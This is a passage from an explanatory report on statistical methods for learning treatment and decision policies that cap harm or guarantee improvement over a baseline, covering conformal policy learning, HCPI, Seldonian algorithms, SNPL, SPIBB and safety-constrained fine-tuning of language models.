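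For each new patient, the method tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm her, meaning that she would succeed without it and fail with it. She gets the treatment only if the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough to give a p-value no higher than the cap α.

The hospital could easily calculate a p-value if it knew which past patients the treatment harmed or would have harmed. Because it doesn't know, it flags everyone who might be in that group. It flags treated patients who had a bad outcome and untreated patients who had a good one. This includes everyone the treatment harmed or would have harmed, but also many people it would not harm, so the method is cautious.

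To reduce unnecessary caution, the method keeps only the more informative flags, a step that Jin and Egami call selective calibration. If patients have a 55% chance of success untreated and a 95% chance treated, 55% of the untreated get a flag but only 5% of the treated do. Treatment can harm at most 5% of these patients, so the flags of treated patients are more accurate, and the method discards the untreated patients. Where failure with treatment is more common than success without it, the method keeps the untreated patients instead.

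A separate part of the data supplies models of the two success rates. These determine which arm to keep for each kind of patient, and they rank everyone by estimated gain divided by estimated worst-case harm, the same score that Scauda and colleagues derived. The p-value for a new patient is then

p = (1 + number of flagged patients who rank at least as high as she does) / (1 + number of patients kept).

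If the hospital has kept 199 patients and 7 flagged patients rank at least as high as the new patient, then p = 8/200 = 0.04. This is below a 5% cap, so she gets the treatment. If 12 flagged patients ranked that high, p would be 13/200 = 0.065 and she would not get it. When the aim is the best average outcome, the method also requires her estimated gain to be positive.

#### Why the cap holds

We list the 199 patients and the new one in order of rank. The new patient gets the treatment only if at most 9 flagged patients rank at least as high as she does, because (1 + 9)/200 is 5%. Everyone else whom the treatment would harm carries a flag, so if she is treated and it would harm her, she must be among the first ten people in the order whom it would harm. At most ten of the 200 people can meet that condition, and in an evenly split randomised trial she is equally likely to be any of the 200.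 Her chance of being both treated and harmed is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%.

This argument doesn't depend on the models being accurate, so the cap holds even if they rank people badly, though fewer people then benefit. The cap also holds for samples of any size, as long as new patients come from the same population as the trial. In trials that give some patients a higher chance of treatment than others, the method weights each retained patient by one over her known probability of being kept, and the cap still holds exactly.

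The 5% is an average over possible trials as well as over new patients. A hospital runs only one trial, and its rule may by chance harm more than 5% of new patients. If the flags were perfectly accurate and 199 patients were kept, the rule's worst-case harm would typically differ from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points.

#### Records without randomisation

With observational records, the hospital must estimate each past patient's chance of treatment, so the weights are estimates too. Jin and Egami calculate weights from a model, then adjust them until the retained patients resemble the whole sample in two respects, one of which is their estimated contribution to worst-case harm.

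The cap then holds only in the limit, as the sample grows. This requires overlap, no hidden confounding and some technical conditions. Either the model of treatment chances or the models of success rates must also approach the truth.

If both are right, harm above the cap shrinks faster than the errors in the models as the data grows. With 16 times as much data, errors that shrink at a typical slow rate would halve, and the excess harm would fall to about a quarter. But for any particular set of records, the hospital can't be sure the excess is small.

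In both settings, if the models of success rates approach the truth, the method's average outcome approaches the best that any policy can achieve under the worst-case cap.

#### Simulations

Jin and Egami compared their method, conformal policy learning, with three others in simulated trials of 500 to 2,000 people, with a cap of 10%. The others were the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues, one that treated the estimated limits on harm as correct, and one that maximised the average outcome without any cap. All three harmed far more than 10% of people. Conformal policy learning kept harm at or close to the cap, and its average outcomes were close to the best possible.

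They had paired each person's outcomes in the most harmful way the success rates allowed. This violates Li, Zheng and colleagues' assumption, so the comparison shows how badly their method can fail when the assumption is false, but not how often it is false in practice. In two of the four simulated settings, the data also lacked some of the features that affected outcomes.

In simulated observational data, the method kept harm within a 5% cap when at least one of its two kinds of model was correct. When both were wrong, in a test Jin and Egami designed to make the method fail, harm could exceed the cap by a moderate amount.

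### Conversations about conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami also reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. Some then talked to a GPT model instructed to talk them out of the belief, while the others talked to it about a neutral topic. In the original study, the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

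The reanalysis defined success as a belief score below 50 after the conversation. A person counted as harmed if she would have ended below 50 after a neutral conversation but at 50 or above after the persuasive one. Jin and Egami capped harm at 2.5% and tested the policies on 667 people whose data they had not used to build them.

| Policy | People assigned the persuasive conversation | Success rate | Estimated worst-case harm |
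|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| Conformal, for the best average | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Conformal, to treat the most people | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0 |

Without information about people's features, the harm rate from giving everyone the persuasive conversation could be as high as 10%, because 10% of people succeed after a neutral one. Using features such as the initial strength of belief lowers this limit to 3.9%. The version that aims for the best average mainly picks people with firm beliefs, who are unlikely to drop below 50 without the persuasive conversation and so are unlikely to be harmed by it. People's trust in AI and familiarity with it made little difference to who was picked.

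In the worst case, that version would harm about 10 fewer of the 667 people than giving everyone the persuasive conversation. It would also persuade about 13 fewer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is, and the true number harmed could be far smaller than the worst case. The estimates are also imprecise. The 2.5% figure has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the test data alone can't show that the worst case is below the cap.

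Splitting the outcome at 50 also hides changes that don't cross 50. Someone who would have scored 60 after a neutral conversation but scores 90 after the persuasive one doesn't count as harmed.

### Treated and harmed

The guarantee limits the chance that a person is both treated and harmed. It doesn't limit the share of treated people who are harmed, which can be much larger:

| Share of people treated | Largest share of the treated who may be harmed, with a 5% cap |
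|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

If a cap allows at most 5% of all patients to be harmed, a hospital that treats one patient in ten can leave almost half of those it treats worse off, even when the treatment helps on average. Jin and Egami point out that treating 5% of people at random always satisfies a 5% cap, even if the treatment harms everyone who receives it.

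The guarantee limits harm across everyone, so it allows more risk to the people treated when there are fewer of them. The difference is small in the conspiracy study, where the policy picked 91% of people and a worst-case harm of 2.5% overall is about 2.7% of those picked. It matters much more for a treatment that suits few patients. The cap that Scauda and colleagues use has the same weakness.

A hospital could instead cap harm as a share of the people whose treatment changes. In the example with 600 patients, a 10% cap of this kind would let it move all 200 type 2 patients, all 100 type 1 patients on A and 50 of those on C. At most 35 of the 350 would be harmed. But the 200 type 2 patients account for only 10 of those 35, and up to 20% of the type 1 patients moved from C could be harmed. Under this cap, moving more low-risk patients allows the hospital to do more harm to the others.

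Protecting every subgroup requires a separate cap for each. Jin and Egami suggest comparing a new patient only with past patients from the same subgroup, which limits the chance that someone in that subgroup is both treated and harmed. Each decision then uses much less data. With n past patients in the subgroup, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so under a 5% cap, nobody in a subgroup with fewer than 19 past patients gets the treatment, however well it works.

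## How can data show that a new policy is no worse than the baseline on average?

Unlike the harm rate, the average outcome under a policy doesn't depend on the coupling, so a hospital can estimate it without allowing for the worst case. But because the hospital's records are limited, the policy that looks best in them may do so only by chance.

### The guarantee

Suppose a learning method takes the records D and returns a policy π_D. Writing V for the value of a policy, the method achieves safe policy improvement if

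Pr(V(π_D) ≥ V(π0) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the failure probability and ζ is the margin. If the outcome is survival, with δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01, then at most one in 20 sets of records may lead to a policy that causes more than one extra death per 100 patients.

The probability comes from the records, which would have been different with other patients. Each policy's value is fixed but unknown. The guarantee therefore describes how often the method would fail across the different sets of records a hospital could have collected, and a hospital that uses it once can't tell whether its own records made it fail. A method that always returned the baseline would never fail, so we also need to know how often a method finds a better policy when there is one.

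### Importance weighting

The hospital has records from an old policy and wants to know what would happen under a new one. Suppose the ward gave a drug to 20% of patients of some kind, and the new policy would give it to 80% of them. Each treated patient gets an importance weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each untreated patient gets 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Out of 100 such patients, the 20 treated ones count as 80 and the 80 untreated ones count as 20, which is the mix the new policy would produce. Multiplying each outcome by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the average outcome under the new policy, given overlap and no hidden confounding.

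For a series of decisions, we multiply the ratios for all the steps:

weighted return = return × [π(A1 | X1)/πb(A1 | X1)] × [π(A2 | X2)/πb(A2 | X2)] × …

where πb is the policy that produced the data. This product can become very large or very small. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin at every step, and the new policy always takes the first action. Each ratio is then either 2 or 0.

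| Steps | Records with a weight above zero | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

A record's weight has a mean of 1 for any number of steps, but its variance is 2^T − 1 after T steps. With 20 steps and 10,000 records, the hospital would probably have no record with a nonzero weight, and its estimate would be zero. If it had one, the estimate would be about 105 times that patient's return.

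Smaller changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared ratio is 1.04. The variance of the weight is then 1.04^T − 1, which is about 1.2 after 20 steps but still reaches about 50 after 100. The lower variance is one reason some methods, described in the next section, keep the search close to the baseline.

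### Choosing a candidate and testing it

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose the lowest acceptable value of a policy. If that is the baseline's value, their guarantee is the one above with ζ = 0. Their method, HCPI, has four steps:

1. Split the records at random, with one fifth for searching and four fifths for testing.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate policy.
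3. Use the second part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, which is a number that the true value falls below with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the baseline's value. Otherwise, return "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

A candidate that is worse than the baseline can pass only if the bound is above the candidate's true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds no matter how the search chose the candidate, because the search never used the test records.

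The search uses its own records to predict the bound that each policy would get in a test of the planned size. Among the policies predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest estimated value. When records are scarce, this tends to be a policy that looks excellent by chance and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer a second version that considers only mixtures of a new policy and the baseline. For example, if the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

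Suppose the outcome is survival and no importance weight exceeds 10, so every weighted return lies between 0 and 10. The candidate's estimated survival rate is 0.70, the baseline's is known to be 0.50, and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that uses only the range b of the weighted returns and the number n of test cases:

lower bound = estimate − b √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

| Test cases | Lower bound | Decision |
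|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | Keep the baseline |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | Switch to the candidate |

The bound reaches 0.50 at about 3,750 test cases, or about 4,700 records including those used for the search. If weights could be as large as 100, the test would need 100 times as many cases.

A t-test uses the observed spread of the weighted returns instead of their range. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the bound with 1,000 cases is about 0.62, and the candidate passes. The t-test assumes that their average follows a normal distribution, which is close to true in large samples but can be badly wrong when a few records have enormous weights.

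### The HCPI experiments

Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of lower bound. One is exact for any sample size. It caps very large weighted returns, which can only lower their average, so the bound stays valid. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap, are only approximate. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to see how much the average varies.

They first tested the bounds on a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and allowed a 5% error rate. The exact bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes.

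They then applied HCPI to Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. With 50 recorded runs, HCPI never changed the policy when it used the exact bound. With 900, it improved the policy, and the version that mixes policies did so with only 400. With 5,000, HCPI reached an optimal policy with all three bounds.

HCPI can also run for several rounds, collecting new data with each policy it accepts. On Mountain Car, with 200 runs in total and either approximate bound, this gave an average return between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single round. The new data come from better policies, which are closer to the ones HCPI evaluates next. With the bootstrap, as few as 50 runs were enough to support an improvement.

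Fewer than 0.6% of the policies accepted on Mountain Car were worse than the required value, although δ allowed 5%. There were no errors in a small grid maze or in a marketing problem based on a large company's data, where the policy chose adverts for visitors to a web page. The marketing results average only 10 trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence.

The guarantee applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. With δ at 5%, this upper bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. In these experiments, Thomas and colleagues also reused old test records in later rounds. They expected the resulting error to be small, but because of this reuse, the strict guarantee no longer holds after the first change of policy.

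### Better policies that fail the test

Tests of this kind reject many policies that are good enough. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tested, in offline learning, whether a policy would keep its costs within a budget. The method wrongly certified a selection of data at most 7.8% of the time, below the 10% allowed. But it certified only four tasks, although the learned policies were safe on twelve, partly because it counted a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as a complete failure. A bound on the average cost certified ten tasks.

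Splitting the data also leaves fewer records for both the test and the search. With 10,000 records in the survival example, testing on 8,000 instead of all of them lowers the bound only from 0.58 to 0.56. The split weakens the search more, because it leaves only 2,000 records for choosing among all possible policies.

Testing many candidates on the same records would avoid relying on a single choice, but it leads to false acceptances. Suppose 20 candidates are all very slightly worse than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. In the survival example with 10,000 test cases, this lowers the bound for a candidate with an estimate of 0.70:

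| Candidates | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| 2,949 | 0.47 |

With 2,949 candidates, the hospital would keep the baseline even though the estimate hasn't changed.

### Testing several cutoffs together

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) deals with policies that treat everyone whose score, such as age or predicted benefit, is above some cutoff. It keeps HCPI's split of the data but uses the first part to choose several cutoffs. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds others with larger estimated gains, as long as all of them are expected to pass together.

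Neighbouring cutoffs treat almost the same people, so their test results are strongly correlated. If one passes by luck, its neighbour probably does too, so testing both adds little to the chance of an error. The method simulates these correlations to find how far it must lower the bounds, which is usually less than the Bonferroni correction requires.

The method also tests the difference between the two policies, whereas HCPI compares the new policy with a fixed number. In practice that number is often an estimate, and if it is too low by chance, a policy worse than the baseline can pass. Testing the difference accounts for uncertainty about the baseline, and people who get the same treatment under both policies contribute nothing to the difference.

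The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the error rate is at most δ in the limit as the data grow. In simulations with δ = 0.05, CSPI-MT and a version that tests one cutoff found improvements more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test. In data resampled from the French job-counselling experiment, with age as the score, the two methods found improvements 50% more often than HCPI with a t-test. HCPI with an exact bound never found any. This last comparison puts HCPI at a slight disadvantage, because Cho and colleagues used a plain Hoeffding-type bound instead of the one that caps large weighted returns.

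Another simulation covered a case in which the baseline, treating nobody, was the best policy. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain led to a policy worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time. All the methods that included a test kept their error rates below the chosen level. The paper gives the sample size as both 2,000 and 12,000, so it is unclear which size this result applies to.

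The test can also show who a treatment harms. If the baseline treats everyone and the test accepts a policy that treats only people above a cutoff, the people below the cutoff do worse on average with the treatment than without it.

### Searching and testing on the same data

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) draws up a shortlist of policies and then tests only those, using the same records for both steps instead of splitting the data. Normally this would be a mistake, because the search would favour policies that happen to look better in those records than they really are. SNPL limits this problem by adding random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the pass mark when it draws up the shortlist.

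With enough noise, replacing one record changes the probability of any particular shortlist by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number that the analyst chooses. Cho and colleagues use this bound to calculate how much stricter the later test must be. In their experiments they allowed an error rate of 10%, and their formula requires the test to use about 8.1%. One version of SNPL has an exact guarantee, and another has an asymptotic one.

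One test of SNPL used data from a company's experiment with text messages. A policy had to improve user retention without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. The test had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations, and most differences between policies were small compared with the noise in the data. With 12,000 observations, the exact version of SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99% of runs, compared with 34% for the best of the alternatives, which were HCPI-style splits and a Bonferroni correction. SNPL made no errors. The asymptotic tests with split data were less reliable in small samples. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies they returned broke a constraint.

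The success of SNPL may have little to do with how it chose its shortlist. For this experiment's settings, the paper's formulas give a noise scale of at least 29 at 12,000 observations, although no policy can change an average outcome by more than 1. If Cho and colleagues followed those formulas, their shortlist of ten policies was close to random. But they had already used most of a data set of 1.2 million observations to construct the 2,949 candidates, so many of the candidates were probably good. Testing ten policies also requires much less correction than testing all of them.

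This would also explain why SNPL did badly in simulations with clearer differences between policies. With 500 candidates, it found an improvement in 19% of runs, compared with 63% for Bonferroni and 47% for a split that used a quarter of the data for the search. A hospital with few candidates or strong effects should probably use one of the simpler methods.

Another option is to change the baseline's action for fewer people. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method in which the learned policy can decline to choose an action for some people, who then get the baseline's action. The method then tests the combined policy on held-out data.

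### Harm as a guardrail

In SNPL, retention is the goal and cost is a guardrail, meaning an outcome that must not get much worse. For each guardrail outcome j, the new policy must satisfy

V_j(π) ≥ (1 + w_j) V_j(π0),

where w_j is zero or negative. If w_j = −0.1 and the baseline scores 50, the new policy must score at least 45. For outcomes such as cost, where lower is better, the inequality is reversed.

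A hospital could use a recorded side effect, such as serious bleeding in the sepsis trial, as a guardrail. It can't use the harm rate itself, because records don't contain it, but it can use an upper limit on the harm rate.

Suppose the baseline gives nobody a drug and the new policy gives it to some patients. For each kind of patient the policy would treat, the analyst counts either untreated patients who did well or treated patients who did badly, whichever earlier data suggest is rarer, as in the conformal method in the previous section. Each counted patient scores 1 divided by her chance of being in the group she was in, treated or untreated, and everyone else scores zero. Apart from sampling error, the average score is an upper limit on the harm rate.

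Suppose a trial treated half of its 4,000 patients at random. The new policy would also treat half of all patients, and 5% of those it treated would fail on the drug. If the analyst counts treated failures, the average score should be about 2.5%. The upper 95% confidence bound is then about 3.1% with a t-test and 6.4% with Hoeffding's inequality. With a cap of 5%, the policy would pass using the t-test but fail using Hoeffding's inequality.

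The cap on policy-relative harm has to be a fixed number. The baseline's policy-relative harm is zero, so a cap set as a percentage of it would also be zero.

Unlike the conformal method, which limits harm on average over possible trials, this test gives 95% confidence about the policy the hospital will actually use. It is also stricter, because the estimate must fall below the cap by enough to allow for sampling error.

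When there is only one candidate, adding a harm guardrail doesn't require a stricter δ for each test. To be accepted, a candidate that breaks a constraint would have to pass the test for that constraint, which happens with probability at most δ. But each extra guardrail makes it harder for a good policy to pass all the tests.

### Constraints chosen by the user

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extend this design to any undesirable behaviour that a user can measure. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm a must satisfy

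Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. Methods like HCPI are a special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a fall in the average return. Most Seldonian algorithms use the same steps as HCPI and can also return "no solution found".

A separate constraint is useful when the return and the harm conflict. In one experiment, a policy set the insulin dose that a simulated person with type 1 diabetes injected before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can make it dangerously low. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective still often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, because it chose the policy with the best estimate and the estimates were noisy. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found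 better policies with one to five months of data.

The records in this experiment are days in one person's life, so the test averages over her days and protects her from an increase in her own average risk. A test on a hospital's records would protect patients only on average.

The same design can make predictions fairer. Standard methods used exam scores from 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their grades, and the predictions were on average too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

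Users still have to think of each harm in advance and find a way to measure it, because the algorithm doesn't protect against behaviour that g leaves out. Later work has extended what g can include. UMass' *AI Safety Research* page lists a 2021 method for bounding the variance of a new policy's returns, which would let users constrain how much the results vary as well as their average.

### Tests for language models

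A language model is also a policy, because it gives a probability for each possible response to a prompt. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian test to this process. It uses one learned model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness.

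The search trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores its responses, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no solution, and the developer can keep the original model.

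This test doesn't need importance weights because a developer can run a new model on old prompts and score what it writes, whereas a hospital can't try a new protocol on past patients. This avoids the variance problem, so a few thousand prompts can be enough. The guarantee assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. It could fail if people learned to rephrase harmful requests.

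Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allowing a failure rate of 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. Zero failures in 30 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. But every candidate was safe and passed the test, so the test never had to reject an unsafe model. In a single run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the method met all five safety thresholds they tried, while an earlier method without a test missed the two strictest. These models are very small by current standards, though the test does not depend on model size.

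A larger problem is that the cost model learns only from comparisons between responses, so adding the same constant to every cost would fit the data equally well. A threshold of zero therefore may not separate harmful responses from harmless ones. Comparing the new model's average cost with the original model's on the same prompts would remove the constant and make the test one of safe policy improvement.

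More recent work tests several models or settings at once. *C-SafeGen* (2026) puts an upper bound on a model's risk of unsafe output and tests many configurations while limiting the chance of any false acceptance. *StepCOPS* (2026) certifies a minimum level for the lower end of a model's scores. It replaces the Bonferroni correction with Holm's method, which relaxes the standard each time a candidate passes. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, Bonferroni requires every p-value to be at most 0.01. Holm's method applies the same limit to the smallest p-value, then allows 0.0125 for the next smallest, and so on. The chance of any false acceptance is still at most 5%, and more good candidates can pass.

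*StepCOPS* uses scores from automatic judges and states that its guarantee covers only those scores. A model could pass while doing real harm that the judges miss. More data would make the guarantee more precise, but the judges could still miss that harm.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) goes back to counting losses. Its method fine-tunes a model on new data while trying to preserve safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. For each example of a safe response, it measures the loss by comparing how likely the new and original models are to give that response. It requires this loss to stay below a threshold on most examples, instead of limiting the average loss.

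This requirement is close to a cap on policy-relative harm. Both models can process the same example, so a developer can observe both outcomes instead of assuming how they are related. Meeting the requirement on the training examples doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones. But each held-out example either gets worse or doesn't, so a developer could use an ordinary statistical test to put an upper bound on the share that get worse.

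## How do batch methods improve on a baseline where data are scarce?

A test like HCPI's accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. A hospital may have thousands of records of its common decisions but only a handful of its rare ones, and a policy that improves the common decisions can fail the test because of what it does in the rare ones. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, propose combining the new policy with the baseline state by state. The hospital would follow the new policy where its records are good enough and the baseline everywhere else.

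### A rare drug that looks good by luck

Suppose a ward gives drug A to 99% of patients of a certain type and drug B to the other 1%. Survival is 60% on A and 40% on B, but nobody knows these rates. An ordinary offline learning method estimates both rates from the records and picks the drug with the higher estimate. If the records contain no patients on B, we assume the method gives B the lowest possible value and picks A.

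| Patients in the records | Expected number on B | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100 | 1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 100 | below 0.1% |

Going from 10 records to 100 makes the mistake more likely, because B usually doesn't appear in 10 records but often appears once in 100. If that one patient survives, B's estimated survival rate is 100%.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) reports something similar in a simulated maze. The average result of ordinary learning didn't improve steadily with more data. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large data sets contained only one or two examples of them.

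A ward that makes 50 decisions like this one, with 100 records of each, should expect to get about ten wrong. When decisions come in series, the errors also affect each other, because the method steers patients towards states it has overvalued.

### Minimising regret against the baseline

Petrik and colleagues start by estimating the chance of each next state after each action. They then limit how wrong those estimates can be. If the records contain N examples of action a in state x, the estimated chances differ from the true ones by a total of at most

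e(x, a) = √[2 ln(|X| |A| 2^|X| / δ) / N],

where |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all states and actions at once. The total difference can never be more than 2. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.58 for an action with 20 records, which says very little. It takes about 5,000 records to bring it down to 0.1.

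Any model of the transitions that respects these limits is plausible. Write V_M(π) for the value of policy π in model M. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

the minimum, over all plausible models M, of V_M(π) − V_M(π0).

This is called minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline scores zero, so the best score can't be negative. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

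The two policies should be compared under the same model. In an example from the paper, the new policy earns 1 in the first state and the baseline earns 0. Both policies then reach a second state, where they act identically and receive the same reward, which could be anything from −10 to 10. A standard test compares the new policy's worst case, 1 − 10 = −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and rejects the new policy, even though it earns exactly 1 more than the baseline in every plausible model. With enough uncertainty, even the baseline fails this test when compared with itself.

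The best policy may have to randomise. In another of their examples there are two plausible models, and the table gives the gain over the baseline in each:

| New policy | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

#### Why it is hard to compute

Finding the worst model for a single policy is fairly easy because we can work on one state at a time, shifting probability towards the least valuable next states as far as the records allow. This no longer works when we want the model in which the new policy compares worst with the baseline. A shift that lowers the new policy's value may lower the baseline's even more, so the worst choice in one state depends on the choices in all the others.

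Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Their proof converts a standard logic puzzle, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, into a problem of this kind. Even finding the worst case for a single given policy is NP-hard.

The calculation is easier if we know exactly what the baseline's actions lead to, because the baseline then has the same value in every plausible model and only the new policy's worst case is left to calculate. The paper's approximate method treats these outcomes as known even when they aren't. That is sensible if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, because the records will then contain many examples of it. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline randomises over all the actions, the method would assume no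 error anywhere and become ordinary learning.

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximate method on a simulated business that stores electricity in a battery and trades it as prices change. The problem has 1,000 combinations of state and action, but the physics of the battery is well understood, so they only had to estimate how the price moves between 10 levels. Evidently, using what is already known about a system can greatly reduce the data needed. The approximate method did best in most cases, though the results are averages over only five runs.

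### SPIBB: copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard calculation by restricting which policies they search. Their method is called SPIBB, for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, and has nothing to do with the resampling method in the previous section.) It works like this:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
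2. Mark an action as rare in a state if its count there is below a threshold m.
3. Give each rare action the same probability as the baseline does.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
5. Estimate the values again under the resulting policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

With m = 0 this is ordinary learning, and with a very large m it returns the baseline.

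Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions. The counts below are invented to fit their example, with 100 visits to the state and m = 25, so actions 1 and 4 are rare. The last three columns give each action's probability under each method.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Ordinary learning | SPIBB | Loose SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
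| 2 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimated average | | | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average if action 4 is really worth 0 | | | 1.8 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Ordinary learning always chooses action 4, which has only 20 records. SPIBB moves probability only from action 2 to action 3. Its policy gains 0.4 over the baseline whatever the true value of action 4, because both policies take action 4 equally often.

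The last column shows a loose version of SPIBB that treats the baseline's probability for a rare action as a maximum, so it can drop a rare action that looks bad. That is risky for action 1, which looks bad based on ten records. If action 1 were really worth 10, the baseline would average 3.5, strict SPIBB 3.9, and the loose version only 3.2. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for the loose version, although it did better than the strict one in most of their experiments.

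### What the theorem promises

For the strict version, they prove safe policy improvement with failure probability δ and margin

ζ = [4 Vmax / (1 − γ)] √[2 ln(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ) / m] − G.

Vmax is the largest size a return can have, and G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. G is never negative, because SPIBB could always have chosen the baseline. (The formula in the main text of the paper has the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof has it inside.)

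The theorem assumes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state and bounded rewards. The analyst must know the baseline's probabilities, and the baseline must have produced the records. This last condition lets SPIBB work with few records of the rare actions. Suppose the new policy takes a well-recorded action and then follows the baseline through several rare ones. The records contain at least m examples of that first action and what followed it under the baseline. The proof treats the whole sequence as one step and estimates its outcome directly.

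#### How many records does that take?

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, the logarithm is about 25.6 and the first part of ζ is about 573/√m. In the maze that Laroche and colleagues used, the baseline's value is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6, so no policy can lose more than 0.4 or gain more than 0.2 relative to the baseline.

| Threshold m | Loss the theorem allows, before subtracting G |
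|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 8.2 million | 0.2 |

In the experiments, SPIBB could choose an action freely in a state once the data held enough records of that action there, with the threshold set between about 5 and 100. At those values the theorem's bound on the loss is hundreds of times larger than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. If the estimated gain were the full 0.2, the theorem would rule out a loss only with a threshold of 8.2 million records.

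Part of the required count comes from looseness in the proof. Laroche and colleagues suspect that they could remove a factor of 2 from the first part of ζ, which would cut the count to a quarter, but they haven't proved it. The term 2^|X| is there because the bound allows an action to lead to any state. In the maze, a move can end in at most four places, so an analyst who knew which four could replace 2^25 with 2^4 and would need about 3.5 million records instead of 8.2 million. The saving grows quickly with the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) aims for stronger guarantees of this kind.

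Even a perfect version of the theorem would guarantee only the average return, so in the four-action example many of the people moved from action 2 to action 3 might still do worse.

### Results in mazes and random models

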